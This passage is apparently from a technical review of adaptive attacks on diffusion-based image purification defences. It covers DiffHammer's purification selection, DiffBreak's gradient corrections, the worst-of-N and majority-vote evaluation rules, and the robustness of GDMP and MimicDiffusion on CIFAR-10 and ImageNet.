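| 70% | 70% | over 99.9% | 85% |

A majority vote changes the defence itself, not just how its errors are counted, because the purifier combines ten results before it answers. The answer is still random, so resubmitting an image still helps the attacker. If the 30% image fails a vote about 5% of the time, ten submissions give the attacker a 38% chance of at least one wrong answer. Lucas and colleagues found this effect in randomised smoothing, a defence that takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of an image. Even with 100 copies per vote, its accuracy under repeated attempts was lower than that of a version using the same noise every time.

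Wang and colleagues also worked out how many purifications a test needs. They prove that an unbiased estimate of the chance of surviving M submissions requires at least M purifications. If n of N purifications fail, the best unbiased estimate is

C(N − M, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With three failures in ten purifications, the estimated chance of surviving five submissions is 10/120, or 8%. When M equals N, the formula gives 1 if no purification fails and 0 otherwise, which is the worst-of-N rule. A tester who purifies each image only once and treats the result as its accuracy over ten submissions will overestimate robustness.

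### How DiffHammer selects purifications

PGD+EOT averages gradients over several purifications, which works well if one perturbation can defeat most of them. Wang and colleagues argue that different purifications of the same image often need different perturbations, so their gradients conflict and partly cancel.

Suppose, for example, that a perturbation is a single number. The classifier mislabels 60% of purifications only if the perturbation is close to −1, and the other 40% only if it is close to +1. If the error on each group falls with the square of the distance from that group's point, the average error is highest at −0.2, where the classifier mislabels neither group. An attacker who ignored the smaller group and moved to −1 would succeed 60% of the time. Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this result for two groups whose errors each have a single peak, provided the peaks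 are far enough apart. A real network's error has a much more complicated shape, so the proof shows how averaging can fail but not how often it does.

They suggest that the conflict arises because one class can contain several kinds of image. It may be easier to make the classifier mistake a cat for a dog by imitating one breed than all breeds together, but each purification may pull the image towards a different breed. They tested this idea only on an artificial two-dimensional dataset and say that the causes are not fully understood.

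DiffHammer tries to find the largest group of purifications that one perturbation can defeat, and concentrates on that group. Each attack step works as follows:

1. The attacker purifies the current image ten times with fresh noise. For each purified image i, the attacker records the classifier's error Lᵢ and the gradient gᵢ of that error with respect to the purified image.
2. The attacker searches for one change Δ to the purified images that would make as many of the ten as possible fail.
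3. Each purification receives a weight qᵢ between 0 and 1, which is high if Δ would probably make it fail.
4. The attacker averages the ten gradients using these weights and backpropagates the result through just one of the ten purifications, chosen because its perturbation should also work on the others.
5. The attacker blends this gradient with the one from the previous step and updates the image with AutoAttack's self-adjusting version of PGD.

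The second and third steps use a straight-line estimate of the error:

Δ = argmax Σ σ(Lᵢ + Δᵀgᵢ)

qᵢ = σ(Lᵢ + Δᵀgᵢ)

where σ is an increasing function that converts an error into a number between 0 and 1. These calculations take little time because they don't involve the diffusion model. If one perturbation could defeat every purification, all the weights would be 1 and the attack would reduce to ordinary averaging.

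Wang and colleagues call the fourth step gradient grafting. It assumes that all ten purifications respond similarly to small changes, and so replaces ten slow backward passes through the purifier with one. Computing all ten full gradients lowered DiffPure's average accuracy by a further 3.5 points but took about ten times as long. Skipping the purifier on the backward pass, as BPDA does, raised average accuracy by 27 points.

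The published experiments do not show how much the selection contributes, because none of them turns it off while keeping the rest of the attack. Wang and colleagues also tried four methods from other researchers for making one perturbation work on several classifiers at once. Two of them reduced DiffPure's worst-of-10 accuracy to 25.20% without selecting any purifications, only 2.5 points above DiffHammer's result. DiffHammer was faster, coming close to its best result within about 20 steps, while those two needed 35 or more.

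### Results on CIFAR-10

Wang and colleagues tested attacks on 512 CIFAR-10 images, using the WideResNet-70-16 classifier and the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. They allowed up to 150 attack steps, divided into three attempts. To save time, they shortened DiffPure's denoising from 100 steps to 20 and computed gradients through a ten-step surrogate. They also tested the guided purifier GDMP and LM, the purification stage of Chen and colleagues' defence. LM adjusts the image directly so that the diffusion model predicts its noise more accurately.

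| Purifier | Attack | Average accuracy over ten purifications (%) | Worst-of-10 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | None | 90.98 | 76.56 |
| DiffPure | BPDA | 70.74 | 36.72 |
| DiffPure | Adjoint gradient | 58.61 | 32.03 |
| DiffPure | PGD+EOT | 52.73 | 31.05 |
| DiffPure | DiffHammer | 42.54 | 22.66 |
| GDMP | None | 93.26 | 83.79 |
| GDMP | PGD+EOT | 49.41 | 36.91 |
| GDMP | DiffHammer | 41.64 | 27.54 |
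| LM | None | 87.77 | 74.61 |
| LM | PGD+EOT | 17.99 | 9.38 |
| LM | DiffHammer | 16.15 | 8.01 |

The average over ten purifications is the column comparable to earlier tests, since purifying each image once estimates the same quantity. DiffHammer's 42.54% is close to the 44% to 46% that other groups had measured with full gradients and the same classifier. The PGD+EOT attack in the table was weaker than theirs, perhaps because of its ten-step surrogate. DiffHammer therefore improved considerably on the other attacks that Wang and colleagues ran, but only slightly on the best earlier results. *DiffBreak*, a later study, corrects the gradients that DiffHammer used.

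Even without an attack, DiffPure's accuracy falls from 90.98% on average to 76.56% on worst-of-10, because the classifier mislabels almost a quarter of clean images at least once in ten purifications. The 76.56% is therefore the right baseline for the 22.66% worst-of-10 accuracy under attack. DiffHammer lowers DiffPure's worst-of-10 accuracy by 54 points and its average accuracy by 48.

The stricter rule also makes weak attacks look much stronger. Under BPDA, DiffPure's average accuracy was 28 points higher than under DiffHammer, but its worst-of-10 accuracy was only 14 points higher. The adjoint gradient and PGD+EOT differed by six points in average accuracy and by one point in worst-of-10 accuracy. A low worst-of-10 accuracy alone therefore does not show that an attack is strong.

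### Other datasets and robust classifiers

Wang and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, using 256 images and a limit of 4/255. Under PGD+EOT, DiffPure's average accuracy was 54.30% and its worst-of-10 accuracy was 46.88%. Under DiffHammer, these fell to 38.36% and 31.25%. The gap between attacks was wider than on CIFAR-10, but average and worst-of-10 accuracy differed by only about seven points. DiffPure ran at a noising depth of 0.05 here, a third of the depth that Nie and colleagues used on ImageNet. With less noise, the results probably varied less from one purification to the next, and more of the perturbation may also have survived. We therefore cannot infer from these figures how the published ImageNet version of DiffPure would perform.

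On CIFAR-100, DiffPure's randomness was a serious problem even without an attack. Its clean accuracy averaged 53.18% but was 26.52% when counting the worst of 10 purifications for each image. With perturbations limited to 4/255, DiffHammer reduced these figures to 27.83% and 4.69%.

The researchers also placed DiffPure in front of adversarially trained classifiers. One, trained with a method called AWP, had 60.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without purification. With DiffPure, the strongest of four attacks left it with an average accuracy of 51.75%, and the lowest worst-of-10 accuracy was 35.15%. Purification therefore made this classifier less robust even by average accuracy, which does not penalise randomness. DiffHammer had no clear advantage over the other attacks here. Wang and colleagues believe that adversarial training reduces the conflict between gradients, so ordinary averaging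 works better.

DiffHammer also tested DiffSmooth, a purifier that denoises the image in one step, makes several copies of the result with small random changes, and takes a majority vote over the classifier's predictions for them. Against ℓ₂ perturbations of length 0.5, its average accuracy was 63.18% and its worst-of-10 accuracy was 42.58%. Because all the copies come from a single purified image, the vote cannot correct a bad purification.

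### When the worst-of-N rule is fair

Worst-of-10 measures the risk from submitting an image ten times if the attacker settles on the image first and the tester then purifies it ten times with new noise. Some testers instead check the image after every attack step and count a failure at any step. With ten purifications at each of 100 steps, each image has 1,000 chances to fail. A clean image that fails 0.5% of the time has a 5% chance of failing at least once in ten purifications, but a 99% chance in 1,000. This kind of test could therefore count the image as broken even if the perturbation had no effect.

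An attack may also succeed during the search by luck. To count as a success in one of N real submissions, it has to succeed on the new noise that the deployed purifier draws.

DiffHammer's evaluation meets part of this standard. At each step, it tests the image on ten purifications whose noise the attacker has not yet used, and only then uses those purifications to compute the next gradient. Wang and colleagues also report clean accuracy under worst-of-10. However, their algorithm returns the lowest robustness recorded at any step and does not purify the selected image again at the end to confirm the result.

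The published pseudocode processes one image at a time, so it appears to keep the lowest value for each image separately. If the reported figures follow it, an image could count as broken after a single failure in up to 1,500 purifications, while each clean image had only ten chances to fail. The 22.66% would then overstate the risk from ten submissions, and the average of 42.54% would be too low because each image would contribute its worst set of ten purifications.

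The results at a smaller perturbation limit of 4/255 fit this explanation. DiffPure's average accuracy was 76.27% under BPDA and 69.80% under PGD+EOT, so PGD+EOT was the stronger attack. Yet the worst-of-10 figures were almost identical, at 40.82% and 41.02%. Chance failures that build up over many steps would have this effect, since they depend less on the quality of the attack. This evidence is only indirect, and repeating the test on saved images would settle the question.

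A small experiment by Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, shows how much the two ways of counting can differ. Their paper is mainly about defences based on image compression, but they also attacked Lee and Kim's multi-step purifier. They used a version with nine denoising steps, few enough to compute the full gradient, and ran PGD+EOT for 100 steps on 64 ImageNet images that the defended classifier had labelled correctly. After each attack step, they checked whether the defended classifier still labelled the images correctly.

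Over the second half of the attack, the classifier labelled an average of 28.1% of the images correctly at each step. It labelled only nine of the 64 images (14.1%) correctly throughout the attack. Räber and colleagues present the 14.1% as an estimate of worst-case robustness. The estimate is rough, with a standard error of more than four percentage points, and their limit of 8/255 was twice the usual one for ImageNet.

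The paper does not report how many of the same images would have survived 100 purifications without an attack. The purifier's clean accuracy was only 70.7%, so some of the 64 images had probably been labelled correctly partly by luck and would have failed at some point anyway. The 14.1% also excludes images that the classifier mislabelled before the attack. If the clean accuracy applies to this sample, the corresponding share of all images is about 10%.

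Liu and colleagues avoid most of this problem in their corrected version of AutoAttack. It purifies each candidate image 20 times and uses the results only to choose the image that fails most often. A candidate that fails six of the 20 times ranks below one that fails 15, whereas a worst-of-20 rule would count both as failures.

The correction lowered DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about six points under the usual ℓ∞ limit. Against ℓ₂ perturbations of length 0.5, accuracy fell from 81.84% to 76.37%, close to the 75.78% that Liu and colleagues measured with PGD+EOT. Both drops are much smaller than those produced by switching to worst-of-N. They come from a better choice of attacked image, and the purifier still has to fail in a typical run, not just in its worst one.

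### Resubmission in practice

Whether worst-of-N is the right measure depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. Lucas and colleagues consider systems in which a query takes little effort and carries little risk, while a single success is valuable. The attacker can submit the same image each time and needs no access to the model while doing so. A website that screens uploaded images would be vulnerable to this if it let users resubmit rejected ones.

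Wang and colleagues' main example is logging in, and they mention laboratories where staff have up to five attempts at facial recognition. If an attacked image fools the system in 30% of purifications, five attempts give the attacker an 83% chance of success. Locking the account after three failures still leaves a 66% chance. Only a lockout after the first failure reduces it to the 30% that the single-purification rule measures, and that would also lock out many legitimate users.

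A lockout protects less well if the attacker can try many accounts and needs to get into only one. Storing the answer for each image and returning it whenever the same file arrives would stop exact resubmission from producing a new purification, but the attacker could still get one by changing a pixel slightly. Using the same noise for all images would prevent this too, but only while the noise stays secret.

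An adversarially trained classifier is deterministic, so its accuracy is the same whether each image is scored on one run or on the worst of 10. Comparing it with purifiers on single purifications therefore favours the purifiers when attackers can try again. When attackers get only one attempt, worst-of-10 scoring makes purifiers look less robust than they are. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers estimate how many submissions an attacker could make and test each image with at least that many purifications.

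## DiffBreak's corrected gradients and majority vote, 2024 to 2025

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, argue that mistakes in the code of earlier full-gradient attacks made diffusion purifiers look more robust than they are. They wrote a toolkit that corrects these mistakes and used it to attack DiffPure again. DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48.05% when they purified each final image once, no lower than the figures near 47% from 2023. With a larger classifier, robust accuracy was 17.19% when any wrong label in ten purifications counted as a failure, and 39.45% when the defence took a majority vote over ten.

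The three researchers, from the University of Waterloo in Canada, first posted the paper in November 2024 as *Unlocking The Potential of Adaptive Attacks on Diffusion-Based Purification*. They presented it at the 2025 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems and revised it in February 2026.

### Faults in earlier gradient code

Checkpointing gives the exact gradient only if each denoising step runs the same way on the backward pass as it did on the forward pass. Kassis and colleagues describe several ways in which the two can differ. They measured most of these errors on single CIFAR-10 images as

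‖g − g′‖ / ‖g‖

where g is the correct gradient and g′ the faulty one. The table lists the faults that could affect attacks on DiffPure.

| Fault | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Averaging too few gradients | Averages vary between repeats, less so up to about 64 gradients |
| Rounding the time steps differently | Error of about 100% at a depth of 0.1 |
| Not reproducing the forward calculation exactly | Error of about 0.007% |
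| Misapplying the surrogate gradient | Error of about 100% at DiffHammer's settings |

Most earlier attacks averaged 10 to 20 gradients at each step. Standard attack code purifies copies of the input one after another, so averaging more gradients is slow. Kassis and colleagues purify the copies in parallel, which cuts the time for one averaged gradient from 128 copies from more than half an hour to about 53 seconds. They call ten gradients a practical baseline and recommend at least 64 when accuracy matters. However, a less variable gradient doesn't always make a long attack stronger. When *ADBM* averaged 40 gradients instead of 20 in a 200-step attack, DiffPure's robust accuracy hardly changed.

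The rounding fault involves torchsde, a widely used library for solving stochastic differential equations. It stores the time in a different numerical format from ordinary Python code, and the two formats round differently. If the checkpointing code ignores this, the denoising network receives slightly different times on the two passes. The resulting error exceeded 90% at a depth of 0.03 and reached 100% at DiffPure's depth of 0.1. Kassis and colleagues say only that several earlier attacks probably used this library.

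Failing to reproduce the random noise does not change DiffPure's gradient, because the attacker has stored the image at the start of each step and the noise added after that drops out of the derivative. A tiny error remains when the graphics card's software uses a different algorithm for the same calculation. For guided purifiers, failing to reproduce the noise can matter, and so can another fault on the list, leaving out the part of the gradient that passes through the guidance.

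The misapplied surrogate is specific to DiffHammer. Lee and Kim used their shortened denoising process on both the forward and backward passes. According to Kassis and colleagues, DiffHammer's code ran the longer process on the forward pass, stored its images, and then took steps twice as long on the backward pass. Each long step started from a stored image but did not produce the next image the code used, so the code applied the chain rule incorrectly.

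A gradient with an error of 100% can still be useful to an attack. Kassis and colleagues interpret the rounding error as meaning that the gradient is almost at right angles to the correct one, but two gradients of equal length differ by 100% when they are only 60 degrees apart, and by 141% at right angles. A gradient that points the right way but is much too short also has an error near 100%, and length does not affect PGD, which uses only the sign of each value. DiffHammer's gradients had an error of about 100%, yet it reduced DiffPure's average accuracy to 42.54%, close to the best results from other groups.

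These measurements describe errors in the gradient, not their effect on robust accuracy. Measuring that effect would require running the same attack on the same images with and without each fault.

### Results with one purification

For the 48.05% result, Kassis and colleagues used the WideResNet-28-10 classifier and AutoAttack with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. They ran only 10 attack steps but averaged 128 gradients at each, for a total of 1,280 gradients per image, compared with 2,000 in DiffAttack and 4,000 in the surrogate attack by Lee and Kim.

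They tested 256 images, so the standard error is about 3.1 points and the result is indistinguishable from DiffAttack's 46.88%. Their comparison lists Lee and Kim's result as 48.28%, which puts the new attack slightly ahead. Lee and Kim measured 46.84% with this classifier, but the difference from the new result is too small to matter with either figure.

A longer attack with the corrected gradients might have lowered the score further, but probably not by much. Du and colleagues later ran a full-gradient test with 100 steps on the same classifier and measured 43.53%.

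The main evidence that faulty checkpointing inflated earlier results is a comparison with Liu and colleagues, who measured 62.11% using AutoAttack and checkpointed gradients. Kassis and colleagues attribute the 14-point difference to faults in the earlier gradients. But Liu and colleagues also got 48.93% without any of *DiffBreak*'s corrections, using PGD+EOT with 200 steps and averaging 20 gradients at each step. A longer attack and a better way of choosing the final image can therefore explain almost all of the difference.

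Lee and Kim showed in 2023, by replacing the adjoint method, that bad gradients had inflated DiffPure's original score. There is much less evidence that errors in checkpointing code inflated the later scores. Several groups wrote their own full-gradient attacks and got results in the mid-forties, which would be unlikely if their gradients had been seriously wrong.

The corrected gradient may still have an advantage over the surrogate. In a separate test on WideResNet-70-16 with a majority vote over ten purifications, DiffPure scored 43.75% against surrogate gradients and 39.45% against corrected gradients. Kassis and colleagues say this proves the advantage "unequivocally", but the gap is only 11 images out of 256. The standard error of the difference would be 1.3 points if the corrected gradient broke every image that the surrogate broke and 11 more, and larger if each attack also broke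 images that the other missed.

### Results under stricter rules

The other CIFAR-10 results use different classifiers and attack settings as well as different ways of counting failures.

| How an image counts as broken | Classifier | Attack steps | Gradients per step | DiffPure's robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One purification of the final image fails | WideResNet-28-10 | 10 | 128 | 48.05 |
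| Any of 20 purifications of the final image fails | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 | 10 | 30.86 |
| Any of 20 purifications of the final image fails | WideResNet-70-16 | 20 | 10 | 35.16 |
| Any of ten purifications fails | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 | 10 | 17.19 |
| A majority of ten purifications fails | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 | 10 | 39.45 |

Kassis and colleagues say the 20-purification rule is the one used in Liu and colleagues' corrected AutoAttack. They compare their 30.86% with the earlier 56.25% and attribute the 25-point gap to better gradients. However, Liu and colleagues used the 20 purifications to choose the candidate image that failed most often, and their result almost matched the PGD+EOT result. If a single failure in 20 had been enough, 56.25% would be surprisingly high, because Wang and colleagues found that DiffPure scored only 76.56% on the worst of ten purifications without an attack.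 The two figures therefore probably follow different rules, and much of the gap may come from how failures were counted.

The 17.19% is also hard to interpret as the risk from submitting an image ten times. Kassis and colleagues purified each image ten times after every attack step and counted a failure at any step, so an image had up to 1,000 chances to fail. They measured the clean accuracy of 89.06% with a single purification per image. The drop between the two figures therefore includes failures that would have happened without an attack.

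Increasing the number of purifications per step from 10 to 128 did not lower the score, which was 17.58%. An image that failed once in a thousand purifications would almost certainly fail within the 12,800 the test allowed. About one image in six therefore seems to resist the attack under nearly any draw of noise. For the other images, the test doesn't distinguish those that fail on most purifications from those that failed once by chance.

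In their conference slides, Kassis and colleagues state that worst-of-N results understate robustness and single-purification results overstate it. They propose changing the defence so that a single unlucky purification no longer decides the label.

### Majority vote as a defence

Kassis and colleagues tested majority votes of different sizes on WideResNet-70-16, using 100 attack steps. The last column gives the time to purify all copies of one image in parallel on an A100 graphics card.

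| Purifications per vote | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Purification time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.06 | 35.16 | 5.29 |
| 10 | 91.02 | 39.45 | 6.54 |
| 128 | 92.19 | 47.72 | 26.53 |

Voting improved both clean and robust accuracy, and a vote of ten took only about a quarter longer than a single purification. The attacker averaged ten gradients per step against the first two versions and 128 against the last, so the largest vote scored highest even though the attack on it used the most accurate gradients. Kassis and colleagues report that larger votes help little more.

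The 35.16% for one purification is lower than the other full-gradient results for this classifier, which are about 45%. This is probably because an image could fail at any of the 100 steps, while the other tests counted only the final image. An image that fails 5% of the time with one purification has a 99% chance of failing at least once in 100 steps. The tests of larger votes probably also checked every step, and if so, part of the improvement comes from fewer accidental failures.

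When Du and colleagues checked only the saved final images, averaging the classifier's output over 50 purifications did not improve DiffPure's robust accuracy under PGD. A vote therefore mainly protects against an attacker who resubmits the same image, hoping that one of the random purifications will leave it misclassified. Kassis and colleagues give spam and phishing filters as examples of systems where this can happen.

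They also tested DiffPure on ImageNet with the usual limit of 4/255. Memory limited them to eight purifications per image.

| Classifier | Published by Nie and colleagues (%) | DiffAttack (%) | Any of eight fails (%) | Majority of eight fails (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50-2 | 44.39 | 31.25 | 12.11 | 29.69 |
| DeiT-S | 43.18 | 32.81 | 21.09 | 32.81 |

The majority-vote scores are almost the same as those from DiffAttack, which did not use voting. As on CIFAR-10, the scores are much lower only when a single failure counts as a defeat for the defense. The standard error of the majority-vote scores is about three points, so the test doesn't show that either classifier is more robust than the other under voting. The nine-point gap between the classifiers under the single-failure rule is less likely to be due to chance.

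Voting also slows purification on ImageNet, from about 7 seconds per image with one copy to about 25 seconds with eight. One attack step against eight copies takes about 75 seconds.

### DiffAttack and DiffHammer re-tested

Kassis and colleagues also re-tested the special features of DiffAttack and DiffHammer and found little or no gain over a plain attack with full gradients.

Kang and colleagues got 46.88% with the deviated-reconstruction loss and compared it with the published 70.64%. A plain AutoAttack with full gradients reaches 48.05%, which accounts for all but about one point of that drop. Kassis and colleagues, and later Du and colleagues, also read DiffAttack's code as still using the adjoint method on DiffPure. The added loss may therefore have compensated for poor gradients, in which case only an attacker limited to those gradients would need it.

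Wang and colleagues had used DiffHammer's selection of purifications to lower DiffPure's worst-of-10 accuracy to 22.66%, compared with 31.05% under PGD+EOT. The plain attack by Kassis and colleagues lowered it to 17.19% with the same classifier and fewer steps. Its lead over DiffHammer is less than twice the standard error, but the 14-point gap from the earlier PGD+EOT result is too large to be chance. The older PGD+EOT attack was evidently weak, and the misapplied surrogate is a likely reason. These results are much stronger evidence of a harmful gradient fault than the tests with one purification.

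DiffHammer's results relied on the same faulty code. Wang and colleagues therefore showed that selecting purifications helps when the gradient is poor, but not that averaging all of them is generally a bad strategy.

With 256 images, each worth 0.39 percentage points, the re-test can rule out a large gain from either feature but not a small one. If a feature broke five more images and lost none, the gain would be two points with a standard error of 0.9. Kassis and colleagues give no error bars for their robust accuracies because repeating the attacks would have taken too much computation. The DiffAttack and DiffHammer teams do not seem to have published replies to these criticisms.

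### The low-frequency attack

Majority vote still left DiffPure with some robustness against ordinary perturbations. Kassis and colleagues suggest that random noise dilutes large changes to individual pixels, so few of these changes affect most purifications. They therefore designed an attack that changes whole areas of the image smoothly, and called it low-frequency because neighbouring pixels change together.

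They adapted it from UnMarker, a method that Kassis and Hengartner had developed to remove hidden watermarks from images. The attacker passes the image through a chain of small filters, each of which replaces a pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Every pixel has its own weights, and neighbours with very different colours count less, which keeps the edges of objects sharp. The attacker adjusts these weights together with a direct change δ to the image:

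x′ = F(x + δ)

min over F and δ of m(x′) + c·max( LPIPS(x, x′) − 0.05, 0 )

Here F is the chain of filters, and m is the classifier's score for the right label minus its highest score for any other label, averaged over several purifications. LPIPS measures the visual difference between two images using features that a neural network extracts from them. The constant c is 10⁸ on CIFAR-10 and 10⁴ on ImageNet, which heavily penalizes differences above 0.05. The attack starts with filters that leave the image unchanged and stops when most purifications lead to a wrong label and the difference is within the limit.

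This attack reduced robust accuracy under majority vote to between 0% and 3.13% across the purifiers and classifiers tested. The votes used 128 purifications on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet.

These figures are not directly comparable with the results at 8/255 or 4/255. The LPIPS limit does not restrict the change to any single colour value, so an image can satisfy it and still lie far outside the usual limit. The new attack changes both the shape and permitted size of the perturbation, and the results don't separate the two effects. A test with gradual perturbations that also stay within 8/255 would show how much the shape matters.

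Liu and Wei found that the denoising network removes much of a random change to the image. It should preserve gradual (low-frequency) changes better, because natural images contain many of them. Kassis and colleagues suggest that developers could train classifiers on low-frequency perturbations, but warn that the attacker can choose from a practically unlimited range of filters.

DiffBreak also tested an existing attack that slightly warps the image. With corrected gradients, the attack defeated every system tested, even under majority vote, but it visibly damaged ImageNet pictures.

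### The theorem

Kassis and colleagues give a theoretical explanation for why purification fails. Their target is the idea that a purifier resists attacks because its output is always a natural image. An earlier analysis had expressed the probability of obtaining a purified image x̂ from an input x as

P(x̂ | x) ∝ p(x̂)·exp( −α(t*)·‖x̂ − x‖² / ( 2(1−α(t*)) ) )

where p(x̂) is the probability of x̂ among natural images. A purified image is therefore likely only if it looks natural and is close to the input. Kassis and colleagues object that a real purifier knows p only through a neural network, which an attacker can exploit. The input x also appears in the formula, so even with a perfect network an attacker who changes x changes the probabilities of the possible outputs.

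Their theorem describes what an attack with full gradients does to those probabilities. Let Q(x) be the average probability of a wrong label over all random purifications of x. The classifier itself stays fixed, so x affects Q only by changing which purified images are likely:

∇Q(x) = ∫ P(wrong label | x̂)·∇P(x̂ | x) dx̂

An attacker can't easily calculate the right-hand side, because it requires the probability of every possible purification, but can estimate it by averaging the ordinary gradients through the classifier and purifier over many random runs. The proof shows that, under smoothness conditions, this average converges to the right-hand side as the number of runs grows. Kassis and colleagues conclude that the attack steers the diffusion model towards images that the classifier mislabels.

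Their notation makes the denoising network's parameters depend on the input, and the theorem describes the attack as modifying those parameters. In practice, the attacker changes the image, which changes the network's output but not its weights.

The theorem also applies to many defences that don't use diffusion, such as adding noise to an image and blurring it. It even covers a purifier that ignores its input and returns a random picture. The classifier would then be useless, but the gradient would be zero and no attack could have any effect. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that DiffPure is vulnerable. It gives the direction an attacker should follow, but not how far a change of 8/255 can shift the purified images or how many labels will change.

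It also does not show that the diffusion model is to blame. Chen and colleagues had mainly blamed the classifier, and the same gradient formula would hold for a more robust classifier that labelled most of the purified images correctly.

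## Later purifiers under the same tests

Developers of later purifiers changed the denoising to try to make it more robust than DiffPure's. Two of these purifiers, GDMP and MimicDiffusion, were less robust than DiffPure once attackers had usable gradients. On CIFAR-10, GDMP's robust accuracy fell from 90.06% to about 20%, and MimicDiffusion's fell from 92.67% to 25.78% even with a majority vote. Lee and Kim's multi-step purifier and ADBM started with lower figures, 55.82% and 47.7%, because their developers tested them with stronger attacks. Nearly all the evidence on those two still comes from their developers.

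### How GDMP guides the denoising

*Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced GDMP in the same year as DiffPure. On CIFAR-10, GDMP purifies each image four times in a row and adds only 36 steps of noise each time, whereas DiffPure adds 100 steps of noise once. It also pulls the image towards the input at every denoising step, so that the purified image still shows the same object. In the form that Lee and Kim give, a guided step is

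x ← μ(x, t) − s·Σ·∇D(x, a) + noise

where μ is the average result of an ordinary denoising step, Σ is the variance of the fresh noise and s sets the strength of the guidance. The image a is the input with noise added to match the current noise level, and D measures the distance between x and a.

If D is the squared error, its gradient is 2(x − a), so each step moves the image slightly towards the input a. This helps preserve the object, but it also restores some of the attacker's perturbation, which a contains. Suppose denoising had removed the whole perturbation, and each of 36 steps then moved the image 2% of the way towards a. Guidance would restore 1 − 0.98³⁶, or about 52%, of the perturbation unless the network removed it again.

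Lee and Kim measured this effect by running GDMP with two kinds of guidance and with none. Structural similarity compares local patterns of brightness and contrast instead of individual colour values.

| Guidance | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy under BPDA (%) | Robust accuracy under PGD+EOT with surrogate gradients (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70 | 75.23 | 38.44 |
| Squared error | 89.96 | 75.59 | 24.06 |
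| Structural similarity | 93.75 | 74.02 | 6.88 |

Guidance raised clean accuracy by up to six points and lowered robust accuracy by up to 32. The drop barely shows under BPDA, where the three results lie within two points of each other. A developer who tested only with BPDA would have good reason to choose structural similarity, the least robust of the three. Some of the drop may come from the attack, because guidance keeps the purified image close to the input and could make a surrogate gradient more accurate. That seems unlikely to explain all 32 points.

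Even without guidance, GDMP scored about eight points below DiffPure. A likely reason is that each of its four purifications adds little noise. At a depth of 36 steps, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.13, compared with 0.32 for DiffPure. The largest permitted perturbation therefore shifts the noised image by about 27 standard deviations, compared with ten for DiffPure.

### GDMP under stronger attacks

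GDMP's developers tested it with PGD, BPDA with EOT, and attacks that don't use the model's internals. Kassis and colleagues list its original result as 90.06% under a blind attack, in which the attacker ignores the purifier and attacks only the classifier. Lee and Kim themselves measured 75.59% under BPDA and 24.06% under the surrogate attack, for which they cut each of the four purifications from 36 denoising steps to six.

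Two groups later attacked GDMP with full gradients and got similar results. *ADBM* reports 22.07% with the WideResNet-70-16 classifier, and Kassis and colleagues measured 19.53% with WideResNet-28-10 when they purified each final image once. Kassis and colleagues attribute their attack's advantage over the surrogate attack largely to gradients through the guidance, which they say all earlier attacks had left out. This comparison is weak evidence for their explanation because the advantage is only 4.5 points, with a standard error of about three.

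Other full-gradient attacks were much less effective. Liu and colleagues had measured 40.97% accuracy for GDMP, and the average under DiffHammer was 41.64%. Missing guidance gradients would explain these high figures. Liu and colleagues also used a shorter attack, which might explain their result, although lengthening it lowered DiffPure's score by only seven points.

Kassis and colleagues also tested GDMP under stricter rules, using WideResNet-70-16 and 100 attack steps. Its robust accuracy was 7.03% when a single failure among ten purifications at any step counted against the image. With one purification per step, it was 8.59%. An image still had up to 100 chances to fail in that test, so the difference between 19.53% and 7.03% doesn't measure the effect of the counting rule alone. Majority votes of 10 and 128 purifications raised GDMP's robust accuracy to 16.80% and 32.81%, compared with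 39.45% and 47.72% for DiffPure.

The differences between attacks were also clearer on GDMP than on DiffPure. With corrected gradients and a vote of ten, GDMP scored 25.39% under DiffHammer, nearly nine points more than under the plain attack, so selecting purifications seems to have weakened the attack. DiffAttack lowered the score to 14.45%, but it beat the plain attack by only six images out of 256.

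GDMP and DiffPure performed about equally on ImageNet with the DeiT-S classifier. Both scored about 32.8% with a vote of eight, and they scored 20.70% and 21.09% when any failure counted. GDMP used structural-similarity guidance, the kind that had done the most harm on CIFAR-10, but it purified each image only once, with 45 denoising steps. The test included no unguided version of GDMP, so it is unclear whether guidance was harmless on ImageNet or whether something else made up for its harm.

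### MimicDiffusion

In *MimicDiffusion*, Song and Lai (2023) also objected that the gradient of squared-error guidance contains the perturbation. Their purifier, MimicDiffusion, starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so the attacker's image never enters the denoising directly.

To keep the perturbation out of the guidance as well, they replaced squared error with the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between colour values. Its gradient records only whether each value is too high or too low. If x is the current estimate of the image, c the clean image and δ the perturbation, then

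sign(x − c − δ) = sign(x − c)

as long as every value in x differs from the clean one by more than the perturbation limit. Under that condition, the attacked image guides the denoising exactly as the clean image would.

But guidance is supposed to bring the image close to the input, and the condition fails for any value that gets close enough. The Manhattan distance is smallest when x equals the attacked image, so the guidance then pulls that value towards c + δ rather than c. To limit this, Song and Lai apply guidance only in the middle of the denoising, from 50% to 20% of the noise schedule, and add a second guidance term that enlarges both images fourfold before comparing them.

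They argue that enlargement is a non-linear operation that pushes the images far enough apart for the condition to hold again. But the method they name, bicubic interpolation, is linear, because each new pixel is a fixed weighted sum of neighbouring pixels. It therefore enlarges the perturbation along with every other difference between the images, and there is no clear reason why it should separate the images.

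Song and Lai tested MimicDiffusion with AutoAttack and reported 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 61.35% on CIFAR-100 and 61.53% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure is higher than DiffPure's clean accuracy of 89.02%, so the attack probably had little effect on that dataset.

### Gradients through guidance

In DiffPure, the input enters through the noising formula, and the attacker's gradient flows back along the same path. GDMP adds a second path through the guidance. MimicDiffusion has only the guidance path, because its starting noise doesn't depend on the input.

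The guidance is already a gradient. At each guided step, MimicDiffusion adds

g = −R·∇ₓD

to the image, where D is the distance to the input u and R sets the strength. To find out how g responds to a change in the input, the attacker has to differentiate a second time:

∂g/∂u = −R·∂²D/∂u∂x

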